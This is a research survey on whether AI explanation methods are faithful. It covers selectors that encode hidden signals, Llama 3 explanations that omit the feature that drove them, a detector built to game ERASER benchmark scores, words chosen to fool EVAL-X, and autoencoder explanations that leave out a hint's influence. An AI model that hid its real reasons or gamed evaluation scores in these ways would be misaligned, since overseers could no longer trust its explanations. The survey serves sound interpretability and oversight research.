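The synthetic data provide better evidence for REAL-X, which always selected the switch feature. In those tests it could select any number of features, with a small penalty for each.

Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X on images made of four patches, allowing it to show only one. Two patches showed a colour and two showed a cat or a dog, and the colour determined which animal patch gave the image its label. For every image, REAL-X showed the animal that determined the label and left out the colour, as in the chest-pain example. This selection scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, higher than the −0.61 for an explanation that always showed the same animal patch. Under STRIPE-X, which penalises encoding, REAL-X's selection scored −0.87, lower than the −0.61 for the fixed patch.

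In simulations with five input features and a limit of one feature per explanation, REAL-X hid the switch in the same way on at least 80% of examples. The score rewards this, because under such a limit an encoding explanation can score highest under EVAL-X. REAL-X avoids arbitrary codes like the single pixel, but its explanations can still hide why the visible part matters if the user requires them to be very short.

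### Words that a language model selected

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to an explainer that had not been trained on an explanation score. They generated 10,000 short film reviews from a template. Each review says that "my day" was one adjective and "the movie" was another, then ends either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film.

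They asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to judge the sentiment about the film and explain its verdict by selecting words from the review. Their prompt included two worked examples that explained the role of the ending. They also instructed the model to think step by step and to select "as few words as possible", but also to "include all the words that you looked at".

In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow". Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when the review had the plain ending and only "resplendent" when it had the reversing ending. Nothing else in the review had changed, so the ending must have influenced the selection, but neither explanation included it. In more than 70% of the reviews that Puli and colleagues analysed, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film and omitted the ending.

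This counts as encoding because the explainer's choice of word gives information about the verdict that the word alone does not. A review could use "hollow" to describe the day rather than the film. Once we know that the explainer chose "hollow", we can infer that it describes the film, which makes a negative verdict much more likely.

To put a number on this, Puli and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small language model. One predicted the sentiment from the selected words, as EVAL-X does. The other predicted which words Llama 3 would select, with and without knowledge of the sentiment. The results were

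$$\text{STRIPE-X}=-0.497-20\times 0.114\approx-2.78.$$

The −0.497 is the EVAL-X score, and 0.114 nats is the estimated information in the choice of words. An explanation that does not encode should score at least −0.69, the score of a forecast that ignores the review. Llama 3's selections score far below that, and any weight above about 1.7 would still put them below −0.69, so the result doesn't depend on using a weight as large as 20. At a weight of 20, an error in estimating the information could by itself push a score below −0.69, but the estimated 0.114 nats is more than ten times the error needed.

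We can compare that estimate with an ideal case in which every adjective is clearly positive or negative and the explainer always shows only the adjective that describes the film. Someone who sees "hollow" without knowing why it was chosen should expect a negative verdict with 75% probability. Someone who knows that the explainer chose it can be certain, and if the explainer had not chosen it, the odds would be even. Knowing how the adjective was chosen then adds 0.216 nats of information about the verdict, so the measured amount is about half of what a perfectly consistent explainer would give.

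The sentiment evaluator in this test has an advantage over the one Jethani and colleagues used for digits. It was trained on the five masks Llama 3 chose most often, paired with reviews regardless of which mask Llama 3 had chosen for them. Its training therefore covered the exact masks it had to score, but the mask carried no information about the sentiment.

The test covers one model, one prompt and one artificial template, and the prompt's two instructions conflict. A person asked for the fewest words would probably also answer "hollow". Still, Llama 3 had no co-trained predictor and was not rewarded for compressing its answer. Leaving out the control-flow feature can therefore be an ordinary part of explaining something, which makes it harder to attribute every such omission to training on a score.

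### Better scores for the same explanations

The explanations discussed so far scored lower when the judge changed. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised scores without changing the explanations. They started with the ERASER benchmark's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which require a classifier to judge fragments of a text.

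Fragments don't look like normal documents, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network, a "case detector", to tell complete texts from rationales and from leftovers, and to identify which label the fragment came from. With two labels there are five cases. They then placed the detector in front of the original classifier:

- If the input is a complete text, the original classifier answers as usual.
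- If it is a rationale for some label, the system reports 100% confidence in that label.
- If it is the leftover text, the system reports 0% confidence in that label.

The detector passes ordinary texts on, so their predictions and rationales stay essentially the same. Only the inputs that the benchmark creates for scoring get special treatment.

The rationales were the 10% of words that an existing explanation method ranked highest. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) before and after the change for two datasets, film reviews and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

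| Source of the rationale | Film reviews | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 |

Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ, and sufficiency improved by 0.05 and 0.20 respectively. Sufficiency had little room to improve on film reviews because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the rationales. The classifier was also 77.7% confident with the rationales removed, so comprehensiveness had a lot of room to rise.

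The published comprehensiveness and sufficiency figures for random words are the same for both datasets, which looks like a copying error. Without those rows, the average gains in comprehensiveness are still 0.57 and 0.63, but the gain in sufficiency on film reviews almost disappears. If the film-review figures for random words are right, random words scored 0.65 with the detector, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

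A predictor trained on a selector's fragments could learn to recognise them just as this detector can, even though no ordinary developer would build such a detector by accident.

Hsia and colleagues then turned to EVAL-X, whose judge is separate from the system under test. They took a film-review classifier with 92.5% accuracy and built explanations from its predicted label alone. For a review that the classifier called negative, they showed its words that were most typical of negative reviews in the training data, relative to positive ones, without checking which words had influenced the classifier. EVAL-X recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time with ten words and 92.4% with 100 words. By their criterion, a drop of more than 10% from the classifier's own accuracy would have exposed the method, and neither drop was that large.

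They also showed how to choose words by querying the evaluator directly. Anyone with its weights can search a review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. Someone without the weights can train stand-in evaluators on the same public data and choose words by their combined votes. With 100 words chosen this way, EVAL-X reached 91.0%.

Unlike a one-pixel code, these explanations contain words that are real evidence. "Awful" does suggest a bad review, and EVAL-X correctly treats it as evidence of one. But the explanation leaves out the evidence on the other side and hides that the explainer picked the words to match a verdict already reached. Puli and colleagues classify this as prediction-based encoding. EVAL-X therefore exposes arbitrary codes well but can give high scores to a one-sided selection.

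### Methods that start from an answer

Several popular explanation methods also have one-sided selection built in, even though they aren't trained against a score. SHAP ranks features by how much each one raises or lowers the probability of a class chosen in advance, so choosing a different class changes the ranking. *Don't be fooled* calls such methods class-dependent and includes LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients among them.

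The problem is worst when a researcher asks for an explanation of the true label, which is easy to do on a test set. The paper gives the example of a discharge summary that contains "denies chest pain". Based on the full summary, the patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the patient did return, an explanation of that outcome may omit "denies", and the remaining words may suggest an 80% chance. The explanation seems to predict better than the full summary because the known outcome determined which words were left out.

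*Don't be fooled* proves that this can happen with class-dependent methods but cannot happen, on average, with a method that uses only the input. The experiments test seven class-dependent methods on three medical tasks: detecting a heart condition from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and predicting readmission from discharge summaries. For each patient, an evaluator trained on random masks received the top-ranked 1% of the features, the top 2%, and so on. On all three tasks, when the methods explained the true label, many of them selected features that let the evaluator do better than it did with the full input.

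An imperfect evaluator could produce the same pattern if it handled short inputs better than long ones. Two new methods, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, help check for this because they never receive a label and so cannot leak one on average. Any amount by which they beat the full input must be evaluator error. One beat it slightly on the retinal images and the other on the discharge summaries, but both by less than the class-dependent methods. Leakage therefore appears to explain most of the excess. However, Puli and colleagues cite the retinal experiment as an example of evaluator error, so the size of the leak is least certain there.

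The obvious precaution is to explain the predicted class instead of the true one, so that the explanation depends only on the input. The explanation then cannot score better than the full input on average, though it can still overstate the prediction for an individual patient. With this change, the class-dependent methods no longer did consistently worse or better than the alternatives. REAL-X had the best score on electrocardiograms (narrowly ahead of Grad-CAM), FastSHAP-KL on retinal images, and LIME and a version of SHAP on discharge summaries.

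### Rewording a written explanation

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder could encode information in its descriptions through the choice of synonyms, the order of sentences or the punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. If the score depended on details of wording that no reader would notice, a faithful paraphrase should lower it sharply.

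Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each reduced the variance explained only slightly. The drops did not grow during training, although one might expect them to if the verbalizer and reconstructor were slowly developing a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of hidden messages in these autoencoders, but they expect enough optimisation would eventually produce them.

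Two other rewrites lowered the score much more. One shortened the description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The gap for these rewrites may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both rewrites delete information, so lower scores are expected. That explanation is convincing for the summary, but the coherence result is harder to interpret because when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false. The reconstructor may have been using some of those false claims, or the rewriting model may have removed useful true claims along with them.

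The tests also don't rule out a code based on meaning instead of wording. The false claim that Mia paints, which served as a private code in the template stories, would survive a paraphrase or a French translation, and so would a systematic swap of "agree" and "refuse". All of these tests still used the co-trained reconstructor to score explanations, and it would probably decode a false convention just as well in other words.

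### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto therefore changed the content instead of the wording, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The autoencoder's descriptions of activations from ordinary web text scored 0.84, on the same scale as the template stories. One language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions, and another replaced them one at a time with false alternatives. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if replacing it lowered the score enough, and repeated the count at three thresholds.

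| Fall in score required | Share of claims grounded |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

At the middle threshold, only about 32 of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. This result depends on each edit changing exactly one claim, which the editing model did in 99.3% of cases. Another model that Dingeto tried did this in only 68.4% of cases, and its oversized edits made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large.

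Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a separate test, the score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, their true share would be about 7.5%, but the two tests differ enough that this is only a rough estimate. Repetition may hide more grounded claims, because these descriptions often state the same point in several paragraphs and changing one mention leaves the others in place.

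At first sight, this seems to conflict with the rewriting tests. If the descriptions hold no hidden code and still reconstruct the activation well, one might expect the score to rest on what they say. It does, but mainly on their general meaning. Dingeto also rewrote the descriptions from the Qwen autoencoder, which allows a comparison of both kinds of test on the same system:

| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
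|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide the function words ("the", "of") | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

Suppose a description says a text is about Korean royal history and mentions King Jungjong. Paraphrasing the description or changing the king's name barely affects the score, because both edits keep the subject, which is most of what the reconstructor needs. Hiding all the content words removes the subject too, and the score drops sharply. A description's score can therefore stay about the same when it is paraphrased, which is evidence against a code in the wording, even if nearly all its details are wrong.

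The activations seem to hold little of this detail, at least in a form that is easy to read. Dingeto trained simple linear classifiers to recover facts from a single activation. After correction for chance, the classifiers recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. But the verbalizer was trained to write full, concrete paragraphs, so it probably fills them with details that fit the subject. The score doesn't penalize details that make no difference to the reconstruction.

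This also helps to explain why the template stories gave different results. Those stories varied mainly in the words that filled the slots, so a description could raise its score almost only by using specific words, and some of these became private codes. Web text varies widely in subject, genre and style, and a description can get most of the available score by conveying those. The false details in the Qwen descriptions therefore mostly don't help the reconstructor, whereas many of those in the story descriptions did.

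Anthropic's own analysis of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 points to the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text and check them. Claims about broad themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy for a reader to reliably use the score to decide which individual claims to believe. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the variance explained kept rising.

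## What human and model readers get from the explanations

An explanation can score well with an independent evaluator and still be little use to the person reading it. Some researchers have compared the text an explainer selects with text that people marked, or asked experts to rank the selections. A more recent experiment tested whether a reader can use an explanation to tell a true statement from a false one.

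### Colour words in beer reviews

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues designed an experiment to confirm that the 2016 text method can produce a code in practice. They trained the method to classify beer-review sentences about appearance as positive or negative, and penalized the selector for showing more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The method reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a model given all the words.

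One positive review describes a dark beer with "a huge tan head that gradually collapses, leaving thick lacing" (foam that clings to the glass). The selector showed only "dark-brown/black color" and left out the head and lacing, which are more likely reasons for a good rating. In the review that compared a beer to swamp water, the selected text included "yellow".

Most of these reviews start by naming a colour. Yu and colleagues suggest that the two networks can use some colour words to stand for "positive" and others for "negative". The selector would judge the beer from the remarks about foam and clarity, then show the predictor a colour from the matching group if the review contains one. The predictor would only have to learn which group each colour belongs to. A person who saw "dark-brown" would probably conclude that the reviewer likes dark beer.

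This is weaker evidence of a code than the one-pixel digits. Darker beers may get better ratings for appearance, which would make colour a real but weak predictor of the rating. Yu and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign that the code fitted the training reviews and failed on new ones, but relying on a weak predictor would lower accuracy too. An independent evaluator such as EVAL-X could help distinguish between these two explanations.

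The results are clearer for the variant that gives the selector a predicted label as an extra input. On another set of appearance-only reviews, its selector passed about eight words per review to the predictor, which was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.1% on the full text. Yu and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the words the selector left out. It reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the words left out were chosen at random. The selector therefore removed less of the evidence than random deletion did, even though its predictor did far better than one given random words (74.3%). The separate classifier may have learned something from the pattern of gaps, but that would also be evidence of a code.

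Annotators marked the sentences about appearance in reviews that cover several aspects of a beer. These sentences make up about 18% of the text. Each selector in the table showed 10% of the words. A model given the full text reached 87.6% accuracy.

| Selector | Accuracy | Selected words that lie in marked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7% | 17.8% |
| 2016 method | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 2016 method, given a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |

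The more accurate selector agreed less with the annotators, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one whose selections look worse to people. But the 86.1% agreement doesn't rule out a problem with the 2016 method, because colour words in those sentences also count as agreement.

Yu and colleagues also asked two people who were not authors to guess the sentiment of appearance reviews with the selected words blanked out. When the 2016 method had selected the words, the readers guessed right 63.5% of the time and said that 43.5% of the texts gave them too little information. They had to guess before they could say this, to keep them from choosing "unknown" to save time. A trained classifier reached 74.6% on the words this method leaves out, so it found clues that the two readers missed. When Yu and colleagues' own remedy, which adds a third network, had selected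 the words, the readers' accuracy fell to 58.0%. The readers saw only the leftover words, so the study doesn't show what they would have understood from the rationales themselves.

### Two radiologists and 50 X-rays

Jethani and colleagues had two expert radiologists compare the blocks that four methods selected on 50 chest X-rays, drawn at random from the test set. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the four selections in random order, judged which gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4, with ties allowed.

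REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. With 100 rankings, an average of 1.08 means that REAL-X came first or tied for first at least 92 times. The smallest gap between neighbouring methods is 0.56, about five times the largest published spread (they range from 0.04 to 0.11), so the choice of X-rays is unlikely to explain the order.

The number of readers is a bigger limitation than the number of images, because two radiologists may share habits that others don't. The rankings also cover only one trained selector per method, so they don't show how much the order would change after retraining. Rankings are also relative, so the best of four selections could still be a poor basis for a diagnosis.

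The radiologists also ranked BASE-X, INVASE and L2X differently, although all three had scored close to chance under EVAL-X. This ranking probably reflects how closely the blocks followed the outline of the heart and chest more than how much they reveal about the diagnosis. The radiologists were not asked whether the network had relied on the regions they preferred.

### What readers assume about a highlight

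Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people read a purpose into a highlight, much as they do when another person gives a reason. They say a reader may naturally take the highlight either as a summary, made before the decision, of everything the decision rests on, or as evidence picked afterward to support the decision.

Training a selector and predictor together doesn't guarantee that the highlight is either a neutral summary or evidence for an earlier decision. If the selector has already worked out the answer, the summary isn't neutral. The highlight isn't evidence for an earlier decision either, because the predictor officially decides only after receiving it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that highlighted words have no meaning by themselves, so the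 mismatch arises only when someone interprets them.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example of how a plausible highlight can mislead. A film review calls a documentary about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The system wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews in its training data. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the selector learned from human annotators, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The reader thinks the system just misread that word and doesn't learn about the bias.

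A faithful explanation looks odd whenever the model's actual reason is odd. For this system, a faithful highlight would be "Iran". Annotators would call that a bad reason, so a score based on agreement with people would be lower for "Iran" than for "disappointed". The explanation that hides the fault would then score higher, just when a developer most needs to see the fault.

For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and training a system to be convincing serves a different goal, especially when the decision is wrong. They call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue". Human judgement can still flag some bad explanations, because nobody would accept a single black pixel or the word "the" as a reason. But people would also object to faithful explanations of a bad model, and they would accept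 "disappointed" even if the model had not relied on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for codes in trained systems. They gave a classifier only the mask, without the words, and had it predict the system's decision. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 method, compared with 50% for guessing. For FRESH, which trains its extractor and classifier separately, it was right 54.2% of the time. The two methods were much closer on a set of product reviews (60.8% and 58.4%), and on one medical dataset the mask gave no information about the 2016 method's decisions. Another test used text length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters to predict the 2016 method's decisions on IMDB reviews. The predictions were right 57.8% of the time when these features came from the selected words, and 51.2% when they came from the full text.

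Jacovi and Goldberg say these results don't prove that the predictor uses such signals. An honest selector could leave similar traces, for example if people use more words to complain than to praise. But the results do show that information was available in a form no reader would think to look for.

Their proposed alternative, *predict-select-verify*, reverses the order. A model first makes a prediction from the full text. A selector then looks for a highlight from which the same model makes the same prediction, and the system checks that it does. The highlight cannot cause the original prediction, and the check shows only that the highlight supports it. The check is easy to run, but a one-sided highlight can pass it. Hsia and colleagues later fooled EVAL-X with words chosen to match a prediction already made, and such words would often pass this check too.

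### Readers who cannot predict the selector

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) also attribute the problem to the selector, but they want the selection to come before the decision. They think the selector should gather evidence for every possible answer without favouring one, and that people can't check whether it does so without understanding how it works. They also object that Jacovi and Goldberg's procedure runs the model on texts with words missing, where its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly masked texts in the model's training.

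Zheng and colleagues start from a code much like the toy case, in which a hidden classifier decides and the selector signals the answer by its choice of which opening words to show. Anyone would notice that something is wrong with these highlights. But if the selector instead shows the three most positive words after a positive decision, or the three most negative words after a negative one, the highlights look sensible. The hidden classifier still makes every decision. One could even train a single network to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selector, and it would look like any other rationale model.

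They compare a rationale to the compressed features that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. These features also group similar images in a way people can recognise, yet hardly anyone calls them an explanation, because the network that produces them is a black box.

To test whether people can understand a trained selector, Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story". Human checkers rated 91 of 100 such changes as leaving the sentiment the same, and judged the original rationale still adequate for all 91. Among changes that also left the model's prediction the same, one of the two models selected different words after 33.5%, and the other, which used the 2016 method, after 22.6%. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate, over 70% of the affected words were not the replaced word,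 and many were five or more words away from it.

Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge then studied ten of a model's selections. They were given 20 more pairs of sentences, each an original and a reworded version, and had to match two highlights to the two sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with 40 expected from guessing. With so few answers, the result is consistent with both guessing and a true success rate of 65%. The task was also very hard, since the two sentences differed by one word and the highlights usually by one or two.

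A selection can be unstable without encoding a message. When two words are equally good evidence, a small change can affect which one is selected, and a person's stated reasons might vary in the same way. But in the study, readers with relevant training could not learn from examples how the selector responds to small changes, so they would have little chance of noticing if its choices did carry a message.

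### Picking out the true account

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences that a reader can believe or doubt, so researchers can test whether believing them helps. Denamganaï ran this test on autoencoders that others had released for two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The readers were other models, standing in for the people who would monitor an AI system.

The test used 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model read each transcript and wrote short accounts of its topic, its style, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, it changed a "reality-shifting adventure" to a "time-traveling" one. The changed wording had to be absent from the transcript, and a judge reading the transcript had to prefer the true account to the altered version,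 whichever came first.

A reader receives the autoencoder's explanation of one activation, taken near the end of the conversation, and ranks the accounts. Its score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. But a line-up can give away the answer by itself, for example if an edited account sounds slightly less natural. Denamganaï therefore ran each reader again with the explanation of a different conversation. The result is the reader's floor, and the reported figure is

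$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

A gain of 0% means the explanation didn't help, and 100% means it made the ranking perfect. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.615 when it read Qwen's explanations, against a floor of 0.563, which is a gain of 12%. If every line-up had contained eight rivals (many had fewer), these scores would mean the reader named the true account about 32% of the time with the right explanation and 22% of the time with the wrong one.

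In an easier version, the false options were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to recognise which conversation the explanation came from. The table gives the gains for Qwen. The last column shows the results of the harder test with the true account reworded, so that a reader can't succeed by matching phrases.

| Reader | Recognise the conversation | Reject altered accounts | Reject altered accounts, true one reworded |
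|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| Language model reading the explanation | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Co-trained reconstructor reading the explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% (not significant) |
| Linear model reading the activation | 74% | 17% | 5% (not significant) |

The reconstructor estimates one activation from the explanation and one from each account, then ranks the accounts by how close their estimates are to the explanation's.

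Gemma's explanations were more useful. The language model that read them gained 26% on the altered accounts and 25% after rewording, only about a quarter of what it gained from the transcript. No other reader of Gemma's explanations or activations gained more than 28%. The reconstructor's advantage disappeared after rewording, as it did for Qwen.

The language model scored 0.976 when Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the explanation and the true account, so inattentive reading doesn't explain the low gains. Obscure claims don't explain them either, since a much smaller model, trained to check whether one text implies another, gained 63% from Qwen's transcripts. The transcript's result was near-perfect partly because a similar judge had already used the transcript to filter the rivals.

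A more serious reservation is that the transcript contains the whole conversation, while the explanation describes one activation. The linear model recovered little from that activation that would help reject altered accounts. It estimated a numerical summary of the transcript, and a perfect estimate would have gained 81%, or 60% after rewording, so the method was not the main limit. This fits Dingeto's results for the same autoencoder. The verbalizer may therefore be leaving out details that the activation barely contained, though readers who believe the details it invents are still misled.

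### Could a private code explain the gap?

Denamganaï's relabelling proof allows for explanations that are accurate in a code only the co-trained reconstructor can decode. To test for such a code, Denamganaï gave Qwen's explanations to Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer. Gemma's reconstructor did about as well as Qwen's own. Their gains differed by 0.3 percentage points with the original wording, and after rewording the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

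Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some private conventions. After rewording, it did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï has not explained why. Qwen's explanations separate true from false accounts just as poorly but show no sign of private conventions, so such conventions are unlikely to be the main cause of the poor separation.

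However, the swap could miss a private code. The accounts are in ordinary English, so a co-trained reconstructor that had learned private meanings for certain words would decode the explanation but misread the accounts, and could then fail as often as an outsider. Dingeto's audit of the same Qwen autoencoder makes a large code of this kind less likely, because changing a specific claim seldom affected the reconstruction.

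Training for reconstruction may not be the main cause either. Denamganaï also tested an *Activation Oracle*, a model that learns to answer questions about activations and has no reconstructor. Its descriptions of the text behind Gemma's activations gave the language-model reader a gain of 19%, less than the autoencoder's 26%. The oracle had not been trained on this request or on activations from this layer, so it might do better under other conditions.

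### A hint that changed the answer

Readers could check all of these accounts against the transcript alone, without an autoencoder. Denamganaï therefore built a second test around a fact that the transcript leaves open. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. On one question it chose B. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured D, it switched to D. When the professor favoured B instead, it stayed with B. Qwen gives the hinted letter in both transcripts, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed its answer. The reader had to choose between an account that attributes the answer to the hint and one that attributes it to the model's own knowledge.

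The activation just before the answer contains some of this information. A linear classifier trained to separate the two cases reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But no explanation written at that point mentioned a hint in any of the 465 cases for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma. No reader of the explanations gained more than 8%.

The classifier could succeed partly by knowing the correct answers, because a hint that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints often pointed to the right one. Denamganaï checked for this shortcut using questions that Qwen had answered wrongly without a hint, where the shortcut doesn't work. The classifier still reached 0.84 on one set, but that set had only 14 questions, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.96. Denamganaï also chose the position in the text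 where the classifier did best out of nine, which probably inflates its results a little.

The comparison also favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples of this distinction and the verbalizer was not. When the verbalizer received the activation at the end of the hint, its explanations did reflect the hint's content, whether or not the hint later changed the answer. The reconstruction score may be part of the reason that explanations of later activations omit the hint's influence. If that influence shifts the activation only slightly, describing it adds little to the variance explained, so training does little to encourage the verbalizer to mention it.

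## Trials of training changes meant to prevent encoding

A different score, or a change to the networks trained on it, might correct omissions like this one and also remove hidden codes. Researchers have tried several such changes, mostly on text selectors. They usually judge success by an F1 score, which measures how well the selected words overlap with words that people marked. A selector that shows only full stops gets a low F1, but a code made of words from the right sentence can get a high one, so a better F1 is only indirect evidence that a code has gone.

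### A network that reads the leftovers

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, the *complement predictor*, which learns to predict the label from the words that the selector leaves out. The selector trains to make the ordinary predictor accurate and this one inaccurate. Apart from a term that favours unbroken phrases, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}+\lambda_g\max\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{comp}}+h,\;0\}+\lambda_s\max\Big\{\sum_i z_i-s,\;0\Big\}$$

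Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{comp}}$ are the prediction losses of the two predictors, *h* is the margin from the definition of comprehensiveness, and *s* is the number of words the selector may show without a penalty. If the ordinary predictor has a loss of 0.2 and *h* is 0.1, the middle term is zero once the complement predictor's loss reaches 0.3. In the toy case, the text without its first or last word still determines the label, so both losses are zero and the selector incurs the full penalty of λ_g *h*.

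Yu and colleagues prove that a selection that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact minimises this loss. If both predictors are as good as they can be, each term is lowest exactly when the matching condition holds. So if a selection that meets all three conditions exists, every optimal selection must meet them too. The theorem doesn't help when no such selection exists, for instance when a long review repeats its verdict so often that the verdict is still clear after any short selection is taken out.

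Meeting all three conditions doesn't rule out encoding. In the three-bit example, where *c* decides whether the label follows *a* or *b*, suppose the explainer never shows *c*. The complement predictor can then only guess the label, while the ordinary predictor can infer *c* from the mask. The gap between their losses is 0.368 nats, the same as when the explainer also shows *c*. The new term therefore scores the two explanations equally, and a limit of one feature favours the one that hides *c*. This is an inference from Puli and colleagues' proof that ROAR, which also tests the features left out of the explanation, cannot detect this explainer. Their proof doesn't cover the complement predictor.

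The complement predictor helped most in the variant that gives the selector a predicted label, where encoding had been worst. The table shows accuracy for reviews of a beer's appearance and for a task that classifies the relation between two marked nouns in a sentence into one of 19 classes.

| Selector | Beer, selected words | Beer, leftovers | Relations, selected words | Relations, leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
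| 2016 method | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| 2016 method, given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

The share of the label-aware selector's chosen words that were in the marked sentences rose from 68.4% to 85.7% on the reviews that cover several aspects, and accuracy fell by only a point. The full method selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the review that mentioned swamp water.

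The leftovers still allowed 73.6% accuracy on the beer reviews, far above the 51.3% obtained when nothing was left over. The 73.6% may be too low, because it came from the network the selector had trained against, while a fresh network scored the leftovers of the two methods without an opponent. On a third task, finding similar questions in a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, the leftovers were almost as useful as the selection, with ranking scores of 48.4 and 48.6 respectively. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the training schedule and the large number of informative words in each question.

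The training change can also add irrelevant words to the explanation. For a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the full method selected "loans" and "working for", although "software" and "company" were enough. Any word that happens to correlate with the label helps the complement predictor, so the selector learns to include it in the explanation.

### Two selectors that compete

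Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, use a different kind of opponent. For the label "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives an excerpt and predicts which kind of review it came from. The first selector trains to make its excerpts easy to identify as positive, and the second trains to make its excerpts pass as positive. The label "negative" has its own set of three networks.

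Suppose that nearly every review contains a full stop and the first selector shows it in 60% of positive reviews. The second can show it in 60% of negative reviews, so the full stop tells the discriminator nothing. But if "delicious" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, the second selector can show it in at most 2% of its reviews. The first selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in positive reviews. Chang and colleagues prove that the best response of the second selector is to show word *i* with probability

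$$\min\{p_i^{\mathrm{shown}},\;p_i^{\mathrm{present}}\}$$

where $p_i^{\mathrm{shown}}$ is how often the first selector shows the word and $p_i^{\mathrm{present}}$ is how often it occurs in negative reviews.

From this they conclude that their method will not produce codes made of uninformative symbols. The proof treats a text as an unordered set of words that occur independently given the label, and it assumes that the selectors also choose each word independently. Under those assumptions, no word can determine which other words matter, so the proof doesn't cover control-flow features such as troponin, or the ending that reversed the adjectives in the template reviews.

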